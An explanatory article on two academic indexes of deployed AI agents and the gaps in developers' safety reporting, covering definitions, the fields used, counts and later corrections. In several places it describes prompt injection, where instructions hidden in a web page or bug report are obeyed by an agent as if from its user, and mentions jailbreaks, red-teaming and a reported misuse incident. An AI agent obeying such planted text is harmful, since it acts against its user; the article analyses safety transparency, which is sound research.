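# What Indexes of Deployed AI Agents Found Missing from Developers' Safety Reporting

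## What is an AI agent index, and what does it count as safety disclosure?

An AI agent index is a public database that records the same information about each of a set of AI agents already in use. Academic researchers have built two. The 2024 index covers 67 systems as of 31 December 2024, and the 2025 index covers 30 as of 31 December 2025. Both teams examined what developers publish about their agents and found a good deal about what the agents can do but rather little about how safe they are.

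### Agents, models and scaffolding

Broadly, an AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with tools and limited human involvement. If someone wants a flight to Lisbon, a chatbot can suggest airlines and explain the baggage rules, but the person still has to make the booking. An agent can open the airlines' websites, compare fares, fill in the passenger form and, depending on its settings, either ask before paying or pay without asking. Such uses are already ordinary. *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a February 2026 press release from the University of Cambridge, mentions people who book travel and buy tickets through AI-enhanced browsers.

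Such a system has two parts. The underlying model is a large language model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, which takes in and produces text but cannot click on anything by itself. The scaffolding is the software around the model that gives the agent planning, memory, tools and permissions. In the Lisbon example, the scaffolding sends the model the user's request, a list of available tools and the contents of the open web page. The model outputs the next action, such as clicking the search button. The scaffolding performs the click and sends back the new page, and the loop repeats until the booking is complete. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the 2024 index, describes agents of the time in similar terms, with memory stored in the model, in an external module or in both.

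The loop also makes agents vulnerable to prompt injection, their best-known weakness. Text from the web page reaches the model alongside the user's request, so an attacker can hide instructions in the page, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. Whether this does any damage depends partly on the model and partly on the scaffolding, for instance on whether the agent can pay without asking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore treats an agent's safety as depending on its prompts, tools and environment as well as its model.

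"AI agent" has no agreed definition, and neither team offered one. Casper's team looked for four properties: the system can reach a goal without exact instructions, it can affect the world with little human mediation, it behaves as if pursuing an objective, and it can plan over many steps. They left out anything not meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o, a chatbot that could already search the web. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a similar list but added practical tests. An agent had to make at least three tool calls on its own, choose its tools, and have write access to a computer, meaning it could change things there, not only read them.

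The 2025 index also grades agents' autonomy on a five-level scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). At L1, the user directs every step. At L2, the user works alongside the agent, at L3 the user gives advice as a consultant, and at L4 the user steps in only to approve risky actions and clear blockages. At L5, the user only observes and has no control beyond an emergency off switch.

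### Who built the indexes, and why

Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Noam Kolt of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem led the 2024 index and published it in February 2025 with thirteen colleagues, most of them at MIT, Harvard and Stanford. Researchers had already proposed standard documents for datasets ("datasheets") and for models ("model cards"), and a Foundation Model Transparency Index recorded what model developers disclose. Casper, Kolt and their colleagues built the index because nothing comparable existed for agents. Iyer (2025), in *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems*, an article for the policy site Tech Policy Press, also knew of no equivalent.

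Casper's team wanted the index to help users learn the limits of the systems they deal with, developers see what others had built, and auditors decide what to test. They also wanted to give policymakers evidence and the general public a little more information. These aims explain why the entries range from intended uses and the developer's country to shutdown procedures.

Leon Staufer, a master's student at Cambridge, led the 2025 index. Five of its nine authors had worked on the first index, including Casper and Kolt, now its senior authors. The new authors included Kevin Feng, who had devised the autonomy scale with two colleagues, and Yawen Duan of Concordia AI in China, who led the work on Chinese agents. MATS, an AI safety research programme, paid stipends to Staufer and one co-author. The team published the paper in February 2026 and revised it in May. The conference version is in the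 proceedings of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing held in Montreal in June.

The second team covered fewer than half as many systems as the first but raised the number of fields, the separate items of information in each entry, from 33 to 45. Only nine fields carried over unchanged, so a difference between the two years' counts may come from a change in the question.

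### Two lines from one entry

An AI agent index is a catalogue whose entries are short written notes. In the 2025 index, non-empty entries average 14 words. Neither team converted the notes into a score. The 2025 index sorts its 45 fields into six categories: product overview, company and accountability, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, ecosystem interaction (how the agent deals with websites and other software), and safety, evaluation and impact.

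Staufer and colleagues print one entry in full as a sample, the one for Claude Code. This coding agent from the AI company Anthropic runs in a terminal, the window where programmers type commands. They chose it because Anthropic documents it so well that no field reads "None" or "None found", which makes it a best case and a poor guide to the average entry. They report that none of them has a conflict of interest related to Anthropic and that they chose the entry without contacting the company.

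One of the capability fields, "Action space", records what an agent can do to its surroundings. For *Claude Code*, the AI Agent Index lists "File system, bash commands, MCP", meaning the agent can work on files, run commands on the user's computer, and connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for that purpose.

For the safety field "Third-party testing, audits, and red-teaming", the note refers to section 5.2.1 of the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which covers a benchmark named Agent Red Teaming from the company Gray Swan. A system card is a developer's published report on the tests, risks and safeguards of a model or product. The note does not include the result, so the reader has to open the card to learn how often the attacks succeeded.

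Four of the eight safety fields in the Claude Code entry, the fullest in the database, are based on the system card for Opus 4.5, one of several underlying models that users can select. Under the team's guide for the annotators who filled in the fields, tests of a model alone do not count as tests of an agent "unless properly contextualized". The guide doesn't define that phrase, but the card presumably qualified because it has sections on agentic misuse and on attacks against tool use.

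### The eight safety fields

The 2025 AI Agent Index bases its count of missing safety information on eight fields for each of 30 agents, or 240 entries in total. The table lists the fields under the names used in the paper's appendix.

| Field | What it records | Claude Code's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Technical guardrails and safety measures | Guardrails are limits that prevent harmful actions or make the agent ask first. | Read-only by default; user approves edits and commands; filters scan incoming content for injected instructions |
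| Sandboxing and containment approaches | A sandbox is a closed-off environment that keeps the agent away from the rest of a computer or network. | Optional sandbox for commands; agent writes only to its starting folder and subfolders |
| What types of risks were evaluated | The scope of the developer's risk assessment. | Section on agentic misuse in the Opus 4.5 system card |
| (Internal) safety evaluations and results | Safety tests that the developer ran itself, with the results, and whether they cover the agent or only the model. | The same section of the same card |
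| Third-party testing, audits, and red-teaming | Safety testing by people outside the developer; red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. | Gray Swan benchmark in the Opus 4.5 system card |
| Benchmark performance and demonstrated capabilities | Scores on standard tests of ability, as the developer reports them. | Reference to the Opus 4.5 system card |
| Bug bounty programs and vulnerability disclosure | A bug bounty rewards outsiders who report security flaws. | Yes, with a link |
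| Any known incidents or reported vulnerabilities | Safety incidents in 2025, and weaknesses that someone has made public. | "AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign" |

The benchmark field doesn't fit well in a list of safety disclosures because it covers ability. A developer that publishes a good coding score but no safety tests still fills one of the eight fields, so the count, if anything, slightly favors developers who advertise performance.

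The incidents field can instead make developers look less open than they are, because an empty field may mean only that the agent has had no incidents. Claude Code was the only one of the 30 agents with information in all eight fields, partly because attackers had misused it. Security researchers and the press also report incidents, so the information may not come from the developer. The total across all 240 fields is therefore a rough measure of how much safety information is public, not a precise measure of developers' openness. The individual fields are more informative than the total, especially those on internal evaluations and third-party testing.

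Some safety information falls outside the eight safety fields. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits the risks of its AI, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The 2025 index records it under company and accountability, alongside compliance certifications, which are audits against general security or management standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. (The paper's main text mentions compliance under safety, but the appendix and the database do not.) Claude Code's entry lists both certificates and several others. These audits cover how a company manages security and data, and the index does not count them as third-party testing of the agent. A developer could therefore hold every listed certificate and publish a long safety framework, and still have almost nothing recorded in the eight safety fields.

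The 2024 index divided safety disclosure differently. It had one field for safety policies, one for the developer's own safety evaluations, and three for outside testing, covering who did it, what access and methods the testers had, and what they concluded. It also had separate fields for guardrails, restrictions on customers and shutdown procedures, but none for sandboxing, bug bounties or known incidents.

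### What an empty field means

Neither team tested how any agent behaves. Casper and colleagues worked from public information and correspondence with developers. Staufer's annotators read documentation, websites, published papers and governance documents, watched demonstration videos, and opened accounts where they could to look at the interfaces. They did not run even fairly simple experiments, such as checking how agents identify themselves to websites. For agents with open code, they read the documentation and "readme" files but not the code. The index would therefore list a safeguard that a developer described, even if it was never built, and miss any that was built but not documented.

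The 2025 index marks empty fields in three ways. "None found" means that the annotators found no public information. "None" means a confirmed absence. "Not applicable" means that the question does not arise for that agent or company, as with the parent company field in Claude Code's entry. If a vendor states in its manual that its agent runs without a sandbox, the right mark is "None". If there is no information about a sandbox in the manual or any other public source, the right mark is "None found", and the agent may or may not have one.

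The annotators' guide told them to search before marking a field "None found", and to use that label only when they were confident that the information did not exist. If it might exist somewhere, they were to use "UNSURE". When the team sent draft entries to the companies in December 2025, it defined "None found" more cautiously, as meaning only that the team could not find anything public. The published paper also uses this definition, which is safer for anyone using the database. It keeps "None found" separate from "None" so that nobody can present a gap in the documents as proof of a gap in the product.

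The 2024 index did not make this distinction. It used "None" or "Unknown" whenever no information was available, so "None" in the 2024 data means roughly the same as "None found" in the 2025 data. If the 2024 index lists "None" under safety evaluations, the researchers found no evaluations, but the developer may have run some and kept them private.

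## What did the 2024 index find, and how did academic projects differ from companies?

At the end of 2024, most developers of AI agents published instructions for using their systems, and about half released the code, but very few published a safety test. Casper and colleagues based these findings on 67 systems, so the results depend partly on which ones they chose.

### How the team chose its systems

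The team looked for agents from August 2024 to January 2025 by searching the web, reading academic papers, and checking lists compiled by others and leaderboards, which rank systems by their scores on a shared test. The leaderboards included those for SWE-bench, which uses real software problems from the code-hosting site GitHub, and GAIA, which tests general assistants. This kind of search can miss agents whose developers neither write papers nor advertise scores, so the sample probably leans toward developers who publish something.

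The team looked for four properties named in a 2023 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues: underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. For example, a programmer might ask a coding agent to fix a crash without saying which file contains the fault (underspecification). The agent edits the code itself (directness of impact), keeps working until the program runs (goal-directedness), and splits the job into steps such as reproducing the crash, finding the cause and testing the repair (long-term planning). Systems can have each property to different degrees, and the team wanted a combination of them to a significant degree, which left much to judgment.

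The 2024 index excluded plain language models, such as Meta's Llama 3.2, and toolkits for building agents, such as AutoGPT, unless the toolkit came with its own flagship agent. It also excluded systems with one narrow job, such as Globant's Code Fixer Agent, along with unnamed agents that researchers built to test a new benchmark and older open-source agents that could no longer compete with newer ones. Customer service agents, which many companies already sold, did not meet the criteria either. The index did not include OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, because it came out after the cutoff date.

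The team could include systems that did not strictly qualify. The only such systems it included were ones that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Project Mariner. Different versions of the same agent shared one entry.

The team drafted an "agent card" for each system and sent it to the developer for corrections. Only 36% of developers replied. The team finished the cards in January 2025 and linked to copies of the web pages archived as close to 31 December as possible, so that readers can check what developers had published at the time. All 67 cards are online with the raw data, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page. They contain over 2,200 fields in total. The team covered only systems with descriptions in English and included relatively few from developers outside the West.

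### What developers had published by the end of 2024

| What was public | Systems (of 67) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 47 | 70.1% |
| Code | 33 | 49.3% |
| Safety policy | 13 | 19.4% |
| Internal safety evaluations (by the developer) | 5 | 7.5% |
| External safety evaluations (by outsiders) | 6 | 9.0% |

There is some doubt about the last two rows. The text of the paper, by Casper and colleagues, gives five systems with internal evaluations and six with external ones, but a chart in the same paper seems to swap the two figures. If the text is right, at least one system had an external evaluation but no published one by its own developer, which would be odd but possible. Either way, more than nine in ten systems had no published internal evaluation, and more than nine in ten had no published external one.

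These are counts of systems, and some developers had more than one in the index, including Google DeepMind with three and OpenAI with two. Iyer wrote that 13 developers provided information about safety policies, but the paper's figure is 13 systems, so the number of developers may be smaller.

About half of the 67 systems first came out in the second half of 2024, so some of the missing reports may not have been published yet. An agent released in November had been public for only a few weeks when the team took its snapshot. But a recent release is a weak excuse for not reporting safety tests, which are most useful before people start using the product.

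Fifty of the 67 agents specialized in software engineering or in computer use, which means operating a computer's interface much as a person does. Casper and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually does harm through a person who acts on its output, for example by running malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can do the harm itself. A missing safety test is therefore more worrying for a system that can delete files or send messages than for a chatbot.

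### Who published the safety tests

Most of the systems with formal, published safety tests came from a few large companies. Casper and colleagues give Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as examples but do not list the systems. The individual cards show more variation than this, even among the large companies.

Anthropic's entry is one of the fuller ones. The AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* card covers a model that can operate a computer from screenshots. The card's safety evaluations section cites an addendum to Anthropic's model card, in which the company placed the model at ASL-2, the second level on its own scale of AI risk. The outside testing section lists the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes, which tested the model before release, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Their tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and how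 well the safeguards worked. According to the card, the testers reported results but did not say whether the model was safe or fit to release. The guardrails field reads "Unknown", although Anthropic recommended running the agent on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) rather than the user's own PC.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) likewise covers the company's own safety evaluations, red-teaming by outsiders, and tests under its Preparedness Framework. Casper and colleagues use an early version of o1 as their example of a "universal" agent, designed for general-purpose reasoning. OpenAI reports strong results on benchmarks for illicit advice, stereotyped answers and known jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). The blogger thezvi complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that most of the tests were not run on o1 itself. He also thought many of the Preparedness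 scores were too low to be serious measures of its abilities.

A completed safety field doesn't guarantee that the test was good. Casper's team also worried that developers might "game" an index with thin, selective disclosures, and gave this as one reason for not scoring the cards.

The team's rules excluded language models, but the card for Claude 3.5 Sonnet describes it as a language model that "doesn't include scaffolding", and OpenAI describes o1 as a family of language models. Some of the best safety reporting in an index of agents was therefore about models, and it doesn't show how they would behave with a particular set of tools and permissions.

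The AI Agent Index's card for *Mariner*, Google's browser agent, has much less detail. It lists scores of 84% on ScreenSpot and 90.5% on WebVoyager, two benchmarks, and "several relevant commitments" under safety policies. It lists "None" for safety evaluations and outside testing, meaning the team found no results to report. This was less alarming than it would be for a public product, because Google was still keeping Mariner behind a waitlist, but Google did have performance results it could publish.

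Microsoft's Magentic-One falls in between. It is a group of cooperating agents that can browse the web, handle files, and write and run code. Casper and colleagues print its full card as their sample. Microsoft's researchers reported some ad hoc safety tests, including tests for prompt injection, and said these gave "the expected results with no signs of jailbreak". They also recommended precautions such as containers (a kind of sandbox), human oversight and limits on access. The card's three fields on outside testing all read "None". It is unclear from the paper whether Magentic-One was among the five systems with internal safety evaluations, since that depends on how strictly Casper and colleagues counted.

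### Academic projects and company systems

Academic labs developed 18 of the 67 systems, and companies developed the other 49. Iyer attributes the 49 to "big AI companies", but they also include startup products such as the coding agent Devin.

Academic projects differed most clearly from companies in how often they released code. Sixteen of the 18 academic projects did so, or about 89%. Since 33 systems released code in all, 17 of the 49 company systems must have done so, or about 35%. Casper and colleagues also found that academic systems were typically simpler and more open than those from industry.

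Part of this gap comes from the index's inclusion rules. A system had to be either open source or a product in commercial or other consequential use. Companies could qualify with a closed product, but academic labs rarely sell products, so an academic agent with closed code was unlikely to qualify. The team left out some research systems for this reason, such as HoneyComb, an agent for materials science. The 89% figure therefore fairly describes the academic agents in the index, but it probably overstates how open academic agents were in general.

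The paper does not divide the safety counts between academic projects and companies, but the totals set some limits. Five systems had one kind of safety evaluation and six had the other, so at most 11 had either. Most of these came from a few large companies, which leaves at most five for everybody else. The team therefore found no published safety evaluation for at least 13 of the 18 academic projects and at least 38 of the 49 company systems. The true numbers are probably higher, because a system with one kind of evaluation often has the other too, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Academic projects were much more open than companies about code, but there is no sign that they were more open about safety tests.

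SWE-agent, the paper's example of a software engineering agent, shows what one academic project published. Researchers at Princeton built it to fix bugs in GitHub projects by giving a language model such as GPT-4 a small set of simple commands and feedback in a format that suits the model. On an early version of the project's GitHub page, *SWE-agent*, they reported that it resolved 12.29% of the problems in SWE-bench, the best result on the full test at the time. They posted the code and the score before the paper, which they promised for April 2024.

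According to its GitHub description, as recorded by Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, people can also use SWE-agent for "offensive cybersecurity" challenges, exercises in breaking into computer systems. Its MIT license lets anyone copy, change and sell the code.

Some research agents control robots. OpenVLA, the paper's example, is an open-source model that turns images and text into robot actions. Its first author was at Stanford, one of three universities that each developed two of the systems in the index. Agents like this one could cause physical injury, which Casper and colleagues list among the concerns that researchers have raised about agents.

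### Does open code make up for a missing safety report?

Open code helps outsiders check an agent's safety. Anyone can install SWE-agent in a sandbox, give it a bug report containing hidden malicious instructions, and see whether it obeys them. They can also read the code to learn which commands the agent may run and whether it asks for permission first. People outside Google could test Mariner only if they got past the waitlist, and even then they could not see its code.

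Developers of open agents make this argument themselves. OpenHands, which builds an open-source coding agent, argued in 2026 that open software lets more people inspect, test and improve an agent's controls, whereas a closed agent is a "black box". The argument is reasonable, though limited, and OpenHands stands to benefit from it.

Anyone could test the systems with open code, but the 2024 index suggests that few people published any tests. At most six systems had external safety evaluations, and one of them was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose code was closed. The team therefore found no published outside test for at least 28 of the 33 systems with open code.

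For example, the team found no outside safety test of Magentic-One, an agent that Microsoft released as part of AutoGen, its toolkit for building agents. AutoGen had 36,900 stars on GitHub (a star is roughly a bookmark) and 5,300 forks, which are copies that people make to change the code. Few of those stars can have been for Magentic-One itself, which had been out for only about two months, assuming that the card's announcement date of November 2023 is a mistake for 2024. But popularity alone doesn't lead to tests, because a careful test takes time and costs money in model fees, and someone who finds nothing wrong may not write it up.

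Open code also seldom covers the whole agent. SWE-agent and Magentic-One both ran on closed OpenAI models by default or in their main examples. A reader of the code can see the instructions that the scaffolding sends to the model but cannot tell how the model will respond. Finding out requires running the agent many times with each model that people are likely to use, and SWE-agent let users choose their own model.

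Many of the settings that determine how much harm an agent can do are not in its code. OpenHands lists questions that a team using agents has to answer: who may start a job, which data and services the agent can reach, where it runs, and how it gets passwords and other credentials. The people who install the agent answer most of these. In a safety report, the developer can at least tell them which settings it tested and which to avoid, information that is hard to work out from the code.

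Open code seems most valuable for checking an existing safety report. If Microsoft's researchers say they found no problems in their prompt injection tests, an outsider can install Magentic-One and try some injections. Outsiders could test Claude 3.5 Sonnet through Anthropic's paid interface but could not look inside it, so they depended more on Anthropic and the testers it had worked with. They did have test results to read, though, while most of the open agents in the index had code to inspect but no published results to check.

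### How much to expect of a research prototype

There is a decent case for asking less of academic labs. They usually build agents to test ideas, and their first users are other researchers, who presumably know that research code can be unreliable. A small lab has no red team and little money to hire one. It would also be strange to expect every university group to have a safety policy like those Anthropic and OpenAI publish, so an empty policy field means less for a lab than for a company. Early prototypes weren't very capable, either. SWE-agent failed on almost 88% of the SWE-bench problems, and nobody would have relied on it for anything important.

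However, the label "prototype" is a poor guide to how people use an agent. The team left out open-source agents that could not be used competitively off the shelf, so it judged the remaining academic agents ready for practical use. By 7 December 2024, eight months after its release, SWE-agent had 13,821 stars and 1,402 forks, according to Ecosyste.ms. Some of the people who starred or forked it were no doubt researchers, but the license also allowed companies to build products on it.

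Open release also makes mistakes harder to correct. If Google finds a serious flaw in Mariner, it can close the waitlist and switch the agent off, whereas Princeton's researchers can fix their own copy of SWE-agent but not the 1,402 forks. This gives an open academic project a stronger reason to test before release than a company's closed prototype has. Google calls Mariner a "research prototype" too, and it has far more money for testing than a university lab does.

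Low capability is not much protection, because even a weak agent can delete the wrong folder or follow an instruction that an attacker has planted in a bug report. A weak agent may be more likely to make such mistakes, though it would be worse at carrying out a complicated attack.

It seems fair to expect academic labs to report something about safety, even if they are excused from safety policies and paid audits. A lab could describe what it tested, how the agent failed, and where people should and should not run it. Microsoft's researchers did roughly this for Magentic-One, describing informal tests and listing precautions in their technical report, and most university groups should be able to do the same. An agent that moves a robot arm, or that its developers recommend for hacking exercises, should come with somewhat more safety reporting.

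Casper and colleagues suggest that public bodies and academic labs could coordinate risk assessments of agents. The academic projects in the index would be an easy place to start, since testers can download the code of 16 of the 18 without asking permission.

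## What did the 2025 index find, and had disclosure improved?

The 2025 index found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety entries (56%). Published safety frameworks were more common at the end of 2025 than published safety policies had been a year earlier, but outside testing was about as rare as before. Unlike the earlier list, the 2025 list contains no academic projects, so part of any change between the two years comes from the difference in the lists.

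### How the team chose 30 agents

Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates, which they found by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to research the most significant agents at length on the web. One prompt asked for agents that had many users, came from notable companies or were "talked about a lot". This method finds famous products more easily than obscure ones. As a check, the team compared the results with the 2024 index, a Princeton leaderboard for agents and an online directory of more than 600 agents, and consulted two experts on Chinese AI.

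Each candidate then had to meet criteria for agency, impact and practicality as of 31 December 2025. It had to meet every agency criterion, which meant making its own tool calls, having write access to a computer, reaching at least L2 on the autonomy scale and handling loosely worded requests across a range of related tasks.

A product met the impact requirement if it drew at least 10,000 Google searches (or 20,000 GitHub stars, if it was open source), if its developer was worth at least $1 billion, or if its developer belonged to certain groups of prominent AI companies. One such group was the signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Including signatories favors companies that have already promised something about safety, so if it affected the results, it made disclosure look better.

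Claude Code met all three impact criteria. It drew about 349,000 searches in its peak month, and its developer, Anthropic, was valued at $183 billion and appeared on three of the four lists that count toward the developer criterion. Business software usually attracts far fewer searches, so many business agents were probably included because of their developer's valuation.

Agents also had to meet all the practicality criteria: being open to the public, usable without software engineering skill, and able to handle general tasks. The last criterion largely determined which coding agents were included. The team left out GitHub Copilot because it only writes code, but kept Claude Code because it can do other jobs by writing code. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are also in the index. Cursor, Replit Agent and Devin were among the 95 candidates but not the final 30. The dedicated coding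 tools in the index therefore came from three large laboratories, which publish more about safety than most developers do.

The final list has 12 chat applications with agentic tools (such as ChatGPT and Manus), 5 browser agents and 13 agents for business workflows. The browser group, which includes Perplexity's Comet, also covers agents that operate a phone or a desktop computer. The business group is mostly platforms where companies set up their own agents, for instance to update a customer's record whenever an email arrives. For these platforms, the team described the most capable agent that a customer could readily configure, so an entry may describe an agent that few customers run.

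The 30 agents come from 22 developers. OpenAI has five entries, Google three, and Anthropic and Perplexity two each. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together make a third of the agents in the index, which raises every percentage for safety disclosure.

Seven of the authors filled in the entries. Each took particular fields for all 30 agents, so that one person judged every developer's outside testing, for example, by the same standard. A second author reviewed each entry and disagreed with the first on 37 of the 1,350. The team then used GPT-5.2 to search the web for evidence of errors in the entries and checked its suggestions by hand.

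Developers could send corrections from 12 December 2025 to 11 January 2026. Only 23% replied, down from 36% for the 2024 index, and the team received substantive comments on just four of the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues attribute the higher 2024 rate to the academic groups in that index, which often replied. For most of the 2025 entries, there is no sign that the developer checked the result, so the index could have missed a safety test described on an obscure page.

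### What was missing, field by field

Some of the eight safety fields are empty much more often than others. The middle column below comes from a chart in the revised paper, and the right-hand column gives related counts from the paper's text.

| Safety field | Agents with "None found" (of 30) | Related count in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | 9 | 7 describe defenses against prompt injection |
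| Sandboxing | 17 | 9 document a sandbox or virtual machine |
| Types of risk evaluated | 19 | 7 have system cards on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse |
| Internal safety evaluations | 21 | 25 disclose no results |
| Third-party testing | 22 | 23 have no information; 3 have documented tests |
| Benchmarks | 15 | 9 report scores for computer use or coding |
| Bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure | 8 | 18 run a program |
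| Known incidents | 22 | 8 have a known incident or reported weakness |

The two sets of figures don't match exactly. The chart's numbers add up to 133, two short of the paper's total of 135. More importantly, 21 agents have an empty field for internal evaluations, but 25 disclose no results, probably because a developer can fill the field by mentioning that it tests its agent without saying what it found. The figure of 25 is more useful to a reader who wants evidence.

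Outside testing has a similar gray area. Staufer and colleagues list 23 agents with no information and three with documented tests (Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex), which leaves four in neither group. Claude Code must be one of those four, since its entry cites the Gray Swan benchmark but it isn't one of the three. If only those three are counted, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies whose agents had documented outside testing.

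Bug bounties and disclosure programs were the most common, covering 18 agents. But many software companies run a single program for all their products, which they set up before selling any agents. Although such a program gives outsiders somewhere to report flaws, it doesn't show that anyone has looked for them in the agent.

Only four agents had agent-specific system cards, meaning ones that test the agent and not just its underlying model. Staufer and colleagues list them as ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high, because elsewhere in the paper they say two systems have a dedicated card, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Leaving out Claude Code fits its index entry, where the evaluation fields cite sections of the card for a model, Opus 4.5. None of the 30 entries is named Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, so the team presumably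 counted it under one of Google's products.

Published safety frameworks were more common. Fifteen agents had a developer with a framework like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, and ten had a developer with none. The remaining five presumably had something vaguer. The paper's heading for this result says that half of developers publish a framework, but the paper counted agents. If the 15 include all ten agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as seems likely, the other five come from at most five developers. That would make at most eight of the 22 developers, or about 36%.

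Compliance certifications were more common still, and only five agents had none on record.

The index also shows safety-relevant gaps outside its eight safety fields. Twenty agents have a documented way to pause or stop them while they work. Four others, from Alibaba, HubSpot, IBM and n8n, can act on their own but have no documented stop option. Ten agents show the user a detailed record of their actions, and six give a summary of their reasoning. Twelve provide no usage monitoring, or give only a warning when the user hits a limit.

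People other than the user often get even less information. For 21 agents, the team found no stated default on whether to tell people they are dealing with an AI. Sixteen have no clear statement about how they treat websites, including whether they obey robots.txt, the file that lists where automated visitors should not go. Seven publish stable technical identifiers that a website could use to recognize them. Six instead identify themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser and connect from local or home internet addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify that a visit came from it.

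### Were developers more open about abilities than about safety?

The team found no information for 227 of the index's 1,350 entries, or 17%. If those 227 include all 135 empty safety entries, then about 8% of the other entries (92 of 1,110) are empty, compared with 56% of the safety entries.

The assumption is reasonable but needs checking, because the chart behind the 227 shows "known incidents" twice, giving 46 columns for 45 fields. If the team counted the duplicate, the share for the other fields falls to about 6%. At the other extreme, if the 227 somehow excluded every empty safety entry, the share would be about 20%. The gap is large in every case, and the full annotations are available for recounting on Zenodo, a public archive.

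However, the low share elsewhere is a poor measure of how open developers are. Many of the other fields ask for things a company can hardly hide, such as its name, website and country of incorporation. Four of the 45 fields, including the agent's search volume and its developer's valuation, only record whether the agent qualified for the index, and a researcher being able to look up a company's market value doesn't show that the company is open.

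Staufer and colleagues found most of the gaps outside safety in the four fields on how agents deal with websites, other software and people. If the team marked the entries as empty, 37 of the 92 gaps would come from the 21 agents with no stated default on identifying themselves as AI and the 16 with no clear statement about web conduct. Besides saying little about testing, developers published little about how their agents treat people who never chose to use them.

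Developers did describe what their agents can do. The index team could usually establish which model an agent runs on, what it can see and change, and which tools it connects to. For example, twenty agents have documented support for the Model Context Protocol, and nine of the business agents let customers choose the underlying model.

Developers were much less forthcoming with test scores. They report results on coding or computer-use benchmarks for only nine agents (30%), four more than the number with internal safety results (17%). What they disclose about ability is mainly descriptions and lists of tools. This is not very surprising, since a company has to explain what its product does to sell it but doesn't have to publish any scores.

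Leon Staufer said in the University of Cambridge's press release that developers are "much more forthcoming about the capabilities of their AI agent" and called the pattern a weaker form of "safety washing", in which companies talk about safety without giving the evidence. The index supports him best on safety frameworks, since 15 agents have a developer with a framework but only five come with internal safety results, leaving at least ten with a policy and no results. The counts also support the paper's narrower criticism that agents with published benchmark scores often lack safety evaluations, because at least four of the nine agents with scores have no disclosed internal safety results.

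The gap matters more where the agent acts with less supervision. According to the AI Agent Index's page on its 2025 edition, only four of the 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy" disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself. These are not the same 13 as the business agents, since they include Codex and Claude Code. Chat agents mostly operate at autonomy levels L1 to L3, where the user stays involved. Browser agents reach L4 or L5. Business agents are at L1 or L2 while someone is designing them, but often run at L3 to L5 once an incoming email or database change can trigger them.

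### What the team corrected in May 2026

The first public version of the paper, released in February by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) and subtitled *Documenting Technical and Safety Features of Deployed Agentic AI Systems*, reported 133 empty safety entries instead of 135, and 198 empty entries overall instead of 227. Those figures make the contrast slightly starker, with 55% of safety entries empty against about 6% of the rest.

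In a more awkward mistake, the February version swapped the labels for browser and business agents. It reported 67 empty entries out of 104 for browser agents and 25 out of 40 for business agents. Each agent has eight safety fields, so the 104 entries belong to the 13 business agents and the 40 to the five browser agents. The May revision corrected the labels.

| Type of agent | Safety entries | Empty, as printed in February | Empty, February with labels corrected | Empty, May revision |
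|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business workflow | 104 | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Browser | 40 | 64% | 63% | 60% |
| Chat | 96 | 43% | 43% | 44% |

The University of Cambridge had already used the swapped figures in its press release of 20 February, which put browser agents first for missing safety information, at 64%, and described many of the least transparent agents as web browsers. In the corrected figures, business agents are the least documented. The better-known totals did not change in the revision, including two reported in Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026), that 25 agents disclose no internal safety results and 23 have no third-party testing information.

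Neither ranking of browser and business agents deserves much weight. There are only five browser agents, so one more empty entry would raise their share of empty entries by 2.5 percentage points, and the gap between the two groups is only two or three entries. The boundary between the groups is also unclear, since Staufer and colleagues chart Browser Use, an open-source agent that operates web pages, as a business agent but treat it as a browser agent when they discuss autonomy.

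Chat agents are better documented than business and browser agents by a wider margin, but most of the difference between types of agent could come from who develops them. Seven of the 12 chat agents come from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, compared with two of the 13 business agents and one of the five browser agents.

The revision also raised the number of agents with known incidents from five to eight. It left some inconsistencies, such as the chart whose figures still add up to 133, but none of them affects the conclusions.

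In late August, the AI Agent Index website still offered the 2025 edition, which covers 30 agents, so the latest count of this kind dates from the end of 2025. It leaves out agents that became popular later, including OpenClaw, an open-source agent that drew a lot of attention and concern in early 2026.

### Was disclosure better than a year earlier?

Developers appear to have improved on safety policies but hardly at all on external testing. In the 2024 index, 19% of systems had a published safety policy, and in the 2025 index, 50% had a safety framework. The share with external testing went from 9% to 10%. These comparisons need some care, however, because Staufer and colleagues warn that the 2025 index is "a revision rather than a reiteration" of the first.

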